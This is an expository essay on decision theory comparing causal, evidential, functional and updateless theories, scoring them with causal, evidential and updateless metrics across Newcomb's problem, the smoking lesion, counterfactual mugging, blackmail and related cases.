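The grouping also affects EDT's own record. Frank Arntzenius described a case in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells the agent whether her bet will win.

If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 and the Yankees bet $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet $2. Red Sox is better by a dollar in both cases, so EDT always recommends it. Yet the Red Sox usually lose. Over many games, the averages are:

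Always bet on the Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = +$0.70

Always bet on the Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

CDT recommends the Yankees, so CDT agents make money where EDT agents lose it.

Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that a later event brings about an earlier one. They also object that the averages cover the wrong set of acts. According to Schwarz, Ahmed counts a result as foreseeable, in the sense the argument requires, only if the agent can foresee it from the evidence she has when she chooses. An agent who has heard "you will win" should be compared with others who have heard the same, and among them the Red Sox bettors do better.

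This saves EDT's record, but Schwarz observes that once "foreseeably better" means a higher conditional expectation on the agent's evidence at the time of choice, the argument from riches has EDT as a premise. The original version appealed to people's bank balances, which anyone could check, and among the bettors the CDT agents are ahead.

### Weatherson's coins and signals

Weatherson's case has no announced predictions about winning. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and a player called Chooser sees the result. She then announces "Up" or "Down". Her opponent, Demon, hears the announcement but does not see the coin, and tries to guess how it landed. Before the game began, Demon also predicted Chooser's whole plan, meaning what she would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. These predictions are almost always right. Chooser receives:

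| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing, so every theory recommends Up, and Demon knows it. The theories disagree only after tails. If Demon expects Up after tails as well, the announcement "Up" carries no information about the coin and Demon guesses at random. Demon also guesses at random after an unexpected "Down". If instead Demon expects Down after tails, "Up" leads to a guess of heads and "Down" to a guess of tails. Chooser's expected payoffs after tails are therefore:

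| Announcement after tails | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

An EDT agent assumes that Demon has predicted her correctly, so she compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and announces Down. She plans to announce Up after heads and Down after tails, so Demon can work out exactly how the coin landed. She receives 40 or 44, an average of 42.

CDT needs more care, because neither announcement is better in both columns and causalists have several rules for such cases. Weatherson uses Gallow's. It compares how much each act gains over the alternative when Demon has predicted that act, much like the wealth creation that Chloe favours in Gallow's dialogue. Up gains 34 − 22 = 12 and Down gains 44 − 40 = 4, so Gallow's agent announces Up. She announces Up after heads too, Demon learns nothing, and the four payoffs in the Up rows are equally likely:

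(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

Followers of Gallow's theory therefore average 127, while followers of EDT average 42, and everyone can foresee the difference. By Ahmed and Price's reasoning, EDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

EDT loses because of what happens after heads. Both agents then announce "Up", but Demon can tell what the EDT agent's "Up" means and limits her to 40, while Gallow's agent averages 220. After tails the EDT agent does better, receiving 44 against an average of 34 for Gallow's agent. By the evidential metric, EDT is therefore ahead when we score a choice made after tails, but behind when we score whole plans before the toss. Weatherson's case shows that an agent who maximises E[U | A = a] at each choice can be predictably poorer over the whole game, though it does not refute the formula itself.

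The result also depends on a payoff that plays no part in the disputed choice. If we replace the 400 with *x*, Gallow's agent averages (108 + *x*)/4 and the EDT agent still averages 42. EDT therefore comes out ahead for *x* between 0 and 60, although both theories give the same advice as before. Weatherson takes this to mean that average riches measure which theory one would have been best off adopting at the start, and that this has little to do with how well each theory handles the choice after tails. He is arguing against evidentialists who use riches against CDT, not against EDT itself. He leaves open whether defenders of theories that do not judge each choice only by what can still happen may use the argument.

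The example supports only limited conclusions about CDT, because versions of the theory disagree about what to do in it. Frank Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson's version agrees with EDT after tails and also earns 42. Another version permits either announcement, and under Joyce's the answer depends on what Chooser initially expects to do. Gallow's agents also two-box in Newcomb's problem, where they end up poorer than one-boxers, so earning more in one example cannot establish that a theory is better overall.

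Ahmed objected that EDT and CDT players in Wells's game with the light do not start from the same position, because they expect different things of their later selves. Weatherson replies that this objection would also defeat the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem, since one-boxers and two-boxers have different expectations about the opaque box. He adds that the players in his own game have the same beliefs after tails, because they all know that they would have announced Up after heads. This second claim is less secure, though the first reply does not depend on it. A player who knows which theory she follows can work out what Demon expected her to do after tails, and an EDT agent and Gallow's agent would reach different answers.

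### Paying for better news

Lewis objected that EDT recommends managing the news and commends "the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think Newcomb's problem is poor evidence for the objection because other theories recommend one-boxing for reasons unrelated to news. They offer their own case, which is meant to isolate the fault.

Kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they will free their captive, John, and if it lands tails they will torture him. Before doing either, they show him two lights, one after the other. Each light is red or green, and is normally red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. One light is bright and the other dim, in random order, so he never has the same experience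 twice. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a dim red light.

John's probability of torture is 0.9 if he is someone who does not pay and about 0.867 if he is someone who pays. A three-percentage-point difference in the risk of torture matters far more than a dollar or two, so he should pay according to EDT.

Imagine 2,000 captives who always pay and 2,000 who never do. In each group the coin lands tails for 1,000, and the kidnappers torture those 1,000. Among the captives who never pay, 1,000 see a dim red light, and 900 of them face torture. Among those who always pay, 1,090 see one, and 945 of them face torture. Paying turns 90 green lights red, half of them for people who will go free. Payers who see a dim red light are therefore slightly less likely to face torture than non-payers who see one, but the kidnappers torture the same number of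 people in both groups, and the payers spend $2,180 in total.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-forecasting company to add some false warnings, so that each warning is less worrying. EDT would not recommend buying the false warnings in advance, because they don't change the number of migraines. But someone who has just received a warning would be glad to learn that she had bought them. John's payment now is evidence that he also paid earlier, and EDT recommends paying for that evidence.

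Unlike Weatherson's case, this one is an objection to the metric itself. John's evidential score is higher if he pays, and EDT correctly chooses the act with the higher score, but paying does not improve what happens to captives. In Newcomb's problem, a defender of EDT could point to the million dollars that one-boxers take home. Here, the captives who pay are poorer than those who don't, and no safer. Isaacs and Levinstein therefore turn the argument from riches against EDT.

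John's case also differs from familiar ones in which an EDT agent pays to avoid information. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player sees inside the opaque box unless she pays a fee. An EDT agent who looked would take both boxes whatever she saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this. With a 99% accurate predictor, she would pay up to 990,000 − 11,000 = $979,000 to keep the box closed. At any lower fee, she still goes home richer on average than a CDT agent. The fee prevents a later choice that she now expects to regret, whereas John has no later choice that needs preventing.

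The tickle defence does not help EDT here, because the relevant evidence is John's choice itself, not a craving he could notice beforehand. The example also works without the erased memories, since Isaacs and Levinstein can replace John's two rounds with twins who are sure they will choose alike.

A more serious objection concerns how John should learn from a light when he does not know which round he is in. On one view, when he sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once. In the original version of the case, without bright and dim lights, his probability of torture is then about 0.84 whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his money. Isaacs and Levinstein added the difference in brightness to get around this view, since each experience can then occur only once. They maintain that all the major theories of such uncertainty then give 0.867 and 0.9.

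An evidentialist could also require ratifiability, meaning that an act must still look best once the agent has settled on it. Isaacs and Levinstein think this would plausibly change the advice to John. They are sceptical of such requirements, partly because in some problems no act satisfies them. The version of EDT they criticise does not include one.

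## The updateless metric: scoring a policy set in advance

Like the causal metric, the updateless metric uses an intervention, but an earlier one. The causal metric sets the act at the moment of choice, when the contents of the boxes are already fixed. The updateless metric sets the policy before the predictor has studied the agent, so the policy can still affect the prediction.

### The scores in both problems

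In Newcomb's problem, setting the agent's policy in advance means setting her predisposition, which influences both the prediction and her act. The prediction then matches the policy 99% of the time, so one-boxing scores 990,000 and two-boxing scores 11,000.

In the smoking lesion, no arrow runs from the policy to the lesion, so the probability of cancer stays at 0.5 however early the intervention comes. Abstaining scores −500,000 and smoking scores −499,000, the same as on the causal metric.

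EDT therefore leads by 979,000 in Newcomb's problem, and CDT leads by 1,000 in the lesion. The Newcomb scores are the same as the evidential ones, but on the updateless metric the one-boxing policy causes the predictor to fill the box, whereas on the evidential metric one-boxing is a sign that the box is full.

This assumes that the predictor would still be right about an agent whose policy someone had set from outside. A predictor who studies how the agent reasons would notice the new policy, but one who looks only for a gene that most one-boxers carry would not, because the intervention doesn't change the gene. If half of all players have the gene, the box is full half the time under either policy, so two-boxing averages 501,000 and one-boxing 500,000. The updateless metric therefore scores the gene-reading case like the smoking lesion, even if the predictor is right about 99% of ordinary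 players. The evidential metric gives the same scores with either kind of predictor.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two problems by imagining two offers to a CDT agent. The first would bind her, before the prediction, to take one box. The second would bind her, before any cancer spreads, not to smoke. She would accept the first offer because it causes her to have a much better chance of the million, and with the numbers above she would pay up to $979,000 for it. She would refuse the second even if it were free, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without improving her health. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems must differ in some way that matters to the decision, however similar their graphs look.

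### Functional decision theory

Neither CDT nor EDT scores highest in both problems, but an agent who takes one box and smokes would. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose as a replacement for both theories, recommends this combination.

| Procedure | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 11,000 (two boxes) | −499,000 (smokes) |
| EDT | 990,000 (one box) | −500,000 (abstains) |
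| FDT | 990,000 (one box) | −499,000 (smokes) |

An FDT agent thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. This matters when something else computes the same function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the calculators' behaviour "subjunctively depends" on the function. A good predictor has an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, so the forecast depends on the same function as the choice. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and that the opaque box is probably empty. The lesion doesn't compute her decision, so she imagines the same risk of cancer whether she smokes or not.

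FDT has the highest updateless score in both problems, but it doesn't always choose the policy that maximises that score. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin, who must each cooperate or defect in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An FDT agent cooperates because the same reasoning produces both choices. But if the twins are already separate people when one twin's policy is set, setting it doesn't change the other's policy, so defecting scores $1,000 more.

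Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to FDT with the following case. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. The updateless metric favours not having children, because setting the man's policy at any point in his life cannot change what his father did.

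Schwarz also doubts that FDT's central question makes sense. An FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not return. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false supposition, including that the opaque box contains a round square. He asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a given option, which is possible. The updateless metric needs only this simpler supposition, since an agent could have had a different policy without any change to mathematics.

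### Intervening earlier and ignoring observations

The updateless metric applies its intervention earlier than the causal metric does, and it doesn't condition on what the agent later observes. Only the earlier intervention affects the scores above, because the agent observes nothing in either problem. If we delay the intervention in Newcomb's problem until just after the prediction, the scores return to 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing.

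We still need to intervene early when we score a whole plan instead of a single act. In Schwarz's blog post *A plan you shouldn't follow*, an agent can go through a left door to a box containing $7, or through a right door to a room with a black box and a white box, of which she may take one. A psychologist has already predicted which box she would take in that room and has put $10 in it and nothing in the other. Suppose the agent thinks the $10 is equally likely to be in either box. If we set her plan now, "go right and take black" and "go right and take white" are each worth $5, so the best plan is to go left for $7. Yet if she went right and chose for herself, she would take the box the psychologist expected and find $10. If we instead set the plan before the psychologist makes her prediction, the prediction matches the plan, and going right and taking either box is worth $10.

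Ignoring observations is the idea behind updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent does what she would have committed herself to before making any observations. The effect is clearest in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $1,000,000, provided she predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. At 99% accuracy, the two policies score:

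Paying after tails: 0.5 × 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 494,500

Refusing after tails: 0.5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 5,000

An agent who has seen the coin land tails knows that paying will cost her $1,000 and bring her nothing. Paying is the better policy only if we still count the heads case, which she knows did not happen.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In another variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before she chooses. CDT still tells her to take both boxes. EDT is usually said to agree, because once she has seen the million, leaving the $1,000 behind is no longer evidence of good news. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that few of the one-boxers in his undergraduate class turned out to follow EDT. After some discussion, many of the one-boxers agreed that their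 reasoning also supported taking one box when both were transparent.

The predictor's rule needs more care here, because the agent may respond differently to a full box and an empty one. Suppose the predictor fills the large box if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full, and suppose she is right about this 99% of the time. There are four policies:

| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Updateless score |
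|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 11,000 |

CDT and the usual version of EDT both yield the last policy and score 11,000. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 only when the million is there.

This result depends on averaging over all agents, as well as on setting each agent's policy before the prediction. If we averaged only over agents who see a full box, those who take one box would get $1,000,000 and those who take both would get $1,001,000, so taking both would score higher. Taking one box has the higher updateless score because 99% of the agents with that policy see a full box, compared with 1% of the agents whose policy is to take both.

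A different prediction rule would change the best policy. If the predictor instead fills the large box for people she expects to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it *empty*, the best policy is to take only the large box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full, which scores 990,990. The essay *Coherent Care* describes a similar situation, in which it is best to have a policy of leaving the small box when the large one is empty, because an agent with that policy in fact sees a full box.

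### How EDT can take one transparent box

Contrary to the usual view of EDT, Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, find that it "perhaps surprisingly" still takes one box when the boxes are transparent. They represent decision problems as diagrams of random processes with constraints on how they can turn out. The environment produces hidden facts and an observation, the agent receives the observation and acts, and a final step computes the utility. To evaluate an act, they condition the entire diagram on the agent having taken it and then calculate the average utility.

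This is because they condition on the act but not on what the agent saw. Among all agents who take one box, nearly all see a full box, and among all who take both, nearly all see an empty one. The comparison is therefore the same as with opaque boxes: with a 99% accurate predictor, it is 990,000 against 11,000. If we also condition on seeing a full box, the comparison is 1,000,000 against 1,001,000, and an EDT agent takes both. In Di Lavore and Román's own Newcomb model, the prediction always matches the act, so an agent who had seen a full box could not evaluate taking both, because that combination has probability zero.

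EDT normally requires an agent to use all her evidence, including what she sees. Their version leaves out some of that evidence, much as UDT does, though it still evaluates acts by conditioning. Their result therefore doesn't show that the usual analysis of EDT is mistaken.

The forum post *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues for one-boxing without requiring the agent to ignore any evidence. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, then an agent who sees a full box may be the simulation, in which case taking one box causes the predictor to put a million in front of the real agent. Let *s* be the probability that she is the simulation. Taking one box then gains roughly 1,000,000*s* and costs 1,000(1 − *s*), so it is worthwhile if *s* is above about 0.001. In the version of the problem with two simulations, the post puts the probability at two-thirds. CDT and EDT would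 then both recommend taking one box, but only if a simulated agent would care what the real agent receives. The argument also doesn't apply to a predictor who doesn't need simulations.

### What one would want to be, or to build

Someone who is sure that two-boxing is rational should still want to become a one-boxer today if she learns that she will face Newcomb's problem next week. Schwarz, who defends two-boxing, calls it uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. An engineer building a machine to play the game would make it take one box for the same reason, even if she accepted CDT.

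This is a better argument for taking one box than the appeal to average winnings. A causalist can dismiss the averages by pointing out that one-boxing doesn't cause the wealth that goes with it. She can't dismiss the updateless score this way, because the policy does cause the wealth. By her own standards, installing the one-boxing policy beforehand is the best choice. The argument also doesn't oblige anyone to give up smoking in the lesion problem, since nobody would gain by installing a policy of abstaining.

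If everyone agrees on which policy is best to have, it seems odd that a rational agent should need a contract or a brain operation to carry it out. Yudkowsky and Soares see it as an advantage of FDT that its followers need neither, because they act on the policy they would have wanted to commit to, even if they never had the chance to commit.

Causalists reply that the predictor is just rewarding irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a predictor could do this, for example by rewarding people for following "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that this would be no reason to follow it. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she expects people to do, not to how they decide, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million. They add that alphabetical decision theory is known to give bad advice almost everywhere else,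 whereas the rationality of one-boxing is the point in dispute.

### Can a useful disposition lead to irrational acts?

Schwarz accepts that it would be better to be a one-boxer but denies that this makes one-boxing rational. He argues that committing in advance effectively turns your future self into an automaton that only carries out your plan and no longer decides anything based on its information and goals. The argument for committing is therefore about your choice today, and it doesn't settle what someone who still has a decision to make next week should choose.

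Schwarz's main example is blackmail. Someone has found out about an indiscretion that would ruin you, and you can keep it quiet by paying $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will certainly never be in this situation again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are much less likely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

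The updateless metric does not always favour refusing, though. Suppose exposure would cost you $1,000,000 and the blackmailer wrongly targets a proportion *ε* of the people who would refuse, while missing the same proportion of those who would pay. The two policies lose on average:

Paying: (1 − *ε*) × 1

Refusing: *ε* × 1,000,000

Refusing is better only when the blackmailer is wrong about fewer than about one person in a million. At 99% accuracy, refusing loses $10,000 on average and paying loses 99 cents. The more often people who refuse face ruin over a dollar, the lower their policy scores. This makes the example less damaging but doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because if the blackmailer is accurate enough, the best policy still requires some unlucky person to accept ruin.

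Schwarz also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who are already facing a blackmailer, or already looking at a full transparent box, those who follow CDT do better. FDT does better only if we also count its effect on which situations people get into. He agrees that counting this makes sense if we want to know which rule an engineer should build into an agent for life. But the engineer's choice also depends on the environment, since she should not build an FDT agent in a world where someone punishes FDT agents. In a world like ours, he would rather build a CDT agent who cares about other people, or one with enough pride to ruin a blackmailer even when this hurts the agent too. Such an agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but that problem almost never comes up.

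A commenter on the post replied that Schwarz's comparisons rely on situations that are impossible or rare. If the predictor never makes a mistake, nobody who would take both boxes ever sees a full one. If she occasionally makes one, those cases are too uncommon to outweigh the others. Schwarz answered that he had fallible predictors in mind, and he agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but he admits that he cannot prove this test is better.

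Some philosophers think UDT doesn't conflict with CDT and EDT. *Coherent Care* attributes to Daniel Herrmann the view that UDT evaluates policies while CDT and EDT evaluate acts, so we should expect different answers. It also quotes a similar suggestion by Will MacAskill, that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. *Coherent Care* argues against reconciling the theories this way.

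### Which earlier standpoint?

An updateless score depends on what the agent believed beforehand, which a problem may not specify. Researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discuss this difficulty with Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which Rob Bensinger published. Abram Demski of MIRI calls it a basic problem for UDT to determine how much of what she now knows the agent should ignore. He also doubts that real agents have a single starting set of beliefs, rather than a series of only partly coherent ones.

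The answer makes little difference in the two main problems. Smoking leads by 1,000 however common the agent thought the lesion was, and the Newcomb scores depend only on the predictor's accuracy. But the standpoint has to come before the prediction, so the updateless score can rely on beliefs the agent never held. This happens when someone first hears of the game as she walks into the room, because she learns the rules only after the prediction has been made.

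In counterfactual mugging, the starting beliefs can reverse the advice. If the agent thought beforehand that the coin had a 0.999 chance of landing tails, the scores become:

Paying after tails: 0.001 × 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 0.999 × 1,000 = −9

Refusing after tails: 0.001 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10

A natural starting point is easier to find when the predictor tosses a fair coin than when it uses a digit of pi, paying out if the digit is even and asking for money if it is odd. The digit was never random, and an agent with enough computing power could have known it all along. The metric can recommend paying only if it uses beliefs that treat the digit as uncertain. An agent who gets better at arithmetic would then have to decide how much of her new knowledge to ignore.

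The forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* adds that updateless agents with different starting beliefs may adopt very different policies and fail to coordinate. The post still expresses the intuition that it is good to optimise from an earlier standpoint. *In defense of Open-Minded UDT* explores how an updateless agent could improve as she becomes more powerful while still deliberately ignoring certain information when she decides, and suggests transparent boxes as one of the better test cases. Demski says in the exchange that he has at times believed updatelessness is doomed. If it is, an agent who wants to pay in counterfactual mugging needs another justification for doing so.

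### Conditioning on the policy instead of setting it

The updateless metric sets the policy by an intervention. One could instead treat the policy as evidence:

Updateless metric: E[U | do(policy = π)]

Updateless evidential variant: E[U | policy = π]

Carlsmith draws this distinction in the exchange and asks whether FDT and an updateless version of EDT ever give different verdicts. Beckstead suggests the smoking lesion as a possible example.

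In Newcomb's problem the two formulas agree. In the smoking lesion, the answer depends on how the lesion affects people. Suppose it changes the policy itself, so that 90% of people with a policy of smoking are carriers, compared with 10% of those with a policy of abstaining. Having a policy of smoking is then as bad a sign as smoking was on the evidential metric. The variant gives −891,000 for smoking and −108,000 for abstaining, so the agent abstains. Di Lavore and Román's version of EDT likewise takes one box in both forms of Newcomb's problem and abstains in the smoking lesion.

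Now suppose the lesion only produces a craving, as in the tickle defence. All 500 carriers in a population of 1,000 feel it, and so do about 56 of the others. Nine people in ten, whether or not they are carriers, have the policy of smoking if they feel the craving, and the rest abstain regardless. Smoking is still strongly correlated with the lesion, because carriers are much more likely to feel the craving. But the policy is not correlated with it at all, and half the people with each policy are carriers. About 56% of the population feels the craving and would therefore gain 1,000 from the policy of smoking:

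Smoke if the craving comes: −500,000 + 0.556 × 1,000 = −499,444

Abstain regardless: −500,000

Conditioning on the policy and intervening on it now give the same scores, and both favour smoking.

Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, says in the exchange that updateless versions of EDT and CDT differ only if the agent's reasoning about her own beliefs falls short of the Bayesian ideal. An ideal Bayesian can use the tickle defence. He adds that all real agents fall short, so the question remains. Demski makes the stronger claim that even ordinary EDT and CDT recommend the same action in the smoking lesion, but warns that this is not the standard view.

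The exchange also shows that FDT's advice to smoke is less certain than the table suggests. Bensinger says FDT's developers meant to leave open whether an FDT agent should condition or use something like an intervention. They explained the theory in terms closer to CDT because they thought philosophers would find that easier to follow. A version that conditions on the output of the decision function would abstain if the lesion affected that function.

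Demski's own view of EDT would change the Newcomb scores as well. He thinks an EDT agent with enough experience takes one box only if the predictor knows better than she does what she will do. Otherwise, her act gives her no evidence about the prediction beyond what she already knows about her coming choice, so she takes both boxes. She would score 11,000 on the updateless metric, the same as a CDT agent. An agent who conditions on her policy from a standpoint where she doesn't yet know her choice can still treat that policy as evidence about the prediction, and would take one box.

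## Where the three rankings agree and where they part

CDT and EDT choose different acts in both problems. This table shows which of them each metric puts ahead, and by how much.

| Metric | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | CDT, by 1,000 | CDT, by 1,000 |
| Evidential | EDT, by 979,000 | EDT, by 783,000 |
| Updateless | EDT, by 979,000 | CDT, by 1,000 |

The causal and evidential metrics rank the two decision procedures differently in both Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, and they would do so in any other one-off problem where the procedures lead to different choices. The updateless ranking depends on another fact about the problem.

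### Why the causal and evidential rankings are opposed

Suppose that an agent makes a single choice, that the scorer uses the same probabilities as the agent, and that each theory's formula has a unique best act. Call CDT's choice *x* and EDT's choice *y*. If *x* and *y* are different acts, then

E[U | do(A = x)] > E[U | do(A = y)]

E[U | A = y] > E[U | A = x]

The first line holds because CDT picks the act with the highest value of E[U | do(A = a)], and *x* is the only act with that value. The second line holds for the same reason, using EDT's formula. CDT therefore has the higher causal score and EDT has the higher evidential score, regardless of the problem's subject or the number of available acts.

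If *x* and *y* are the same act, all three metrics give a tie. Each metric looks only at what a procedure chooses.

The best acts have to be unique because a tie within one formula can stop the causal and evidential metrics from ranking the two procedures in opposite orders. At the predictor accuracy where EDT is indifferent between one box and two, an EDT agent might take one box. CDT would then lead by 1,000 on the causal metric but tie with EDT on the evidential metric.

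### A medicine with no common cause

The two formulas give the same answer whenever the act is no evidence about the hidden state, since P(s | a) then equals P(s).

Suppose half the people with an illness have a robust constitution and half have a delicate one. A medicine raises the chance of recovery from 0.4 to 0.95 for robust patients and from 0.2 to 0.65 for delicate ones. Patients don't know which constitution they have, and it doesn't influence whether they take the medicine. Recovery has a utility of 1,000, and the medicine's bad taste has a utility of −50.

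Out of 1,000 patients, 600 take the medicine, and 300 of those are robust. On average, 285 of the robust takers and 195 of the delicate ones recover, which is 80% of all takers. Of the 400 patients who decline, 200 are robust. On average, 120 of the 400 recover, or 30%.

To intervene, we give the medicine to everyone or to no one, and average over the whole population:

P(recovery | do(take)) = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.8

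P(recovery | do(decline)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

These are the same rates we found by conditioning. The people who took the medicine have the same mix of constitutions as the population, so their recovery rate is the one we would expect if everyone took it. Taking the medicine is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 50 = 750 and declining is worth 300, so both procedures recommend taking it. Their updateless score is also 750, because a policy of taking the medicine affects recovery only by getting the patient to take it.

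The constitution influences recovery here but not the act, so it isn't a common cause. More generally, Yudkowsky and Soares say that in one-off choices without observations, EDT, CDT and their own FDT all agree when the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the rest of the world.

Now suppose robust people are more likely to take the medicine: 400 of the 500 robust patients take it, but only 200 of the 500 delicate ones do. Constitution is now a common cause of taking the medicine and recovering. The recovery rate is 85% among those who take it and 25% among those who decline, so the evidential scores are 800 for taking it and 250 for declining. The causal scores are still 750 and 300. Both procedures still take the medicine and tie on every metric, although the score for that choice now differs between metrics.

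Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the theories as incompatible whenever causal and evidential beliefs differ. The beliefs differ in this version of the example, and the theories value the medicine differently. But they still give the same advice, because the correlation is too weak to change which act ranks first, or points in the wrong direction. In a problem like this one, a common cause is necessary but not sufficient for the rankings to differ.

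### What decides the updateless ranking

In Newcomb's problem, let δ be the amount by which setting a policy of one-boxing, instead of two-boxing, raises the probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing gives up a sure 1,000, so EDT's updateless lead is

1,000,000δ − 1,000

In Newcomb's problem, δ measures how much the agent's policy influences what is in the box, and it is 0.98 for a predictor who studies how the agent reasons. In the smoking lesion, the corresponding figure is zero because a policy of abstaining doesn't affect cancer. The ranking changes at δ = 0.001, so EDT comes out ahead even if the policy has only a very slight influence on the box.

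Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, derives the same threshold using causal inference theory. He asks what the average utility would be if a policy-maker could make a whole population follow one decision theory. In his model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory can affect the prediction because it may show in her eye movements, body language or neural activity. He assumes that any two theories that recommend the same act affect the prediction equally, which makes his score equivalent to the updateless one here. With *x* for the small sum and *z* for the large one, CDT does better than EDT if switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing forecast by less than *x*/*z*. With the usual sums, *x*/*z* is 0.001.

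Sjölander has a more general theorem for problems like the lesion. Suppose that agents have correct models of their situation, and that their decision theory affects their utility only through the act it recommends. Then no theory that recommends the same act to everyone can score higher than CDT. This is because making people follow such a theory has the same effect as making them perform the act, so the theory's score is E[U | do(A = a)], which CDT maximises. The result holds even if smoking also causes some cancer.

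A problem can fall between the two cases. Suppose the predictor usually looks only for the gene that most one-boxers carry, but sometimes examines how the agent reasons. She is right about 99% of ordinary players with either method. If she examines the reasoning in a proportion *r* of cases, then δ = 0.98*r*, and EDT leads on the updateless metric once *r* exceeds about one in 980. The causal and evidential scores don't depend on *r*.

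In some versions of Newcomb's problem, CDT and EDT recommend the same choice. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, requires that the player have ample time to think after the boxes are filled, because earlier thinking could influence the prediction and CDT might then recommend one-boxing too. He also argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, she might then be the simulation herself, as in the argument about transparent boxes. Neal concludes that CDT and EDT would both recommend taking one box, so the two theories would tie on all three metrics. The first column of the table therefore assumes a predictor who is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing but gives a CDT agent no reason to think that her present deliberation affects what is in the box.

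### When the scorer and the agent know different things

The proof assumes that the agent and the scorer use the same probabilities. If an EDT agent notices the craving described in the tickle defence, she may smoke even though a scorer working from population figures would expect her to abstain. If she does, CDT and EDT tie on all three metrics, and the second column of the table no longer applies.

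An agent can also beat CDT's causal score by knowing more about herself. Sjölander proposes a "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to maximise her own utility from an act instead of the population's average. Suppose that 60 people in a hundred would have a good life only if they smoked and the other 40 only if they didn't, and that a good life is worth 1 and a bad one 0. CDT agents who know only these proportions all smoke and average 0.6, while agents who each know which group they belong to would average 1. CDT's causal score is therefore the highest only among procedures that use the same information, though the comparison between CDT and EDT still holds.

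### Choices over time

The proof shows that CDT has the higher causal score on a single choice. It doesn't follow that CDT has the higher score over a series of choices, even if each choice maximises the causal score when the agent makes it.

The two-day version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's sale is a counterexample. An orthodox CDT agent pays $0.20 on Monday to cancel a sale that she could have declined on Tuesday. An EDT agent refuses both offers and keeps her money. No hidden fact affects either result, so if we score both days together, EDT leads by $0.20 on all three metrics, including the causal one.

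The result is reversed in Wells's game with a coin, a predictor and a light, where by Wells's analysis the CDT agent finishes $2,000 ahead on average. The player's plan neither influences the coin nor gives any evidence about it, so CDT has this lead on all three metrics. In Weatherson's case, EDT does better on one choice but worse over the whole game, which shows the same weakness in the argument from single choices.

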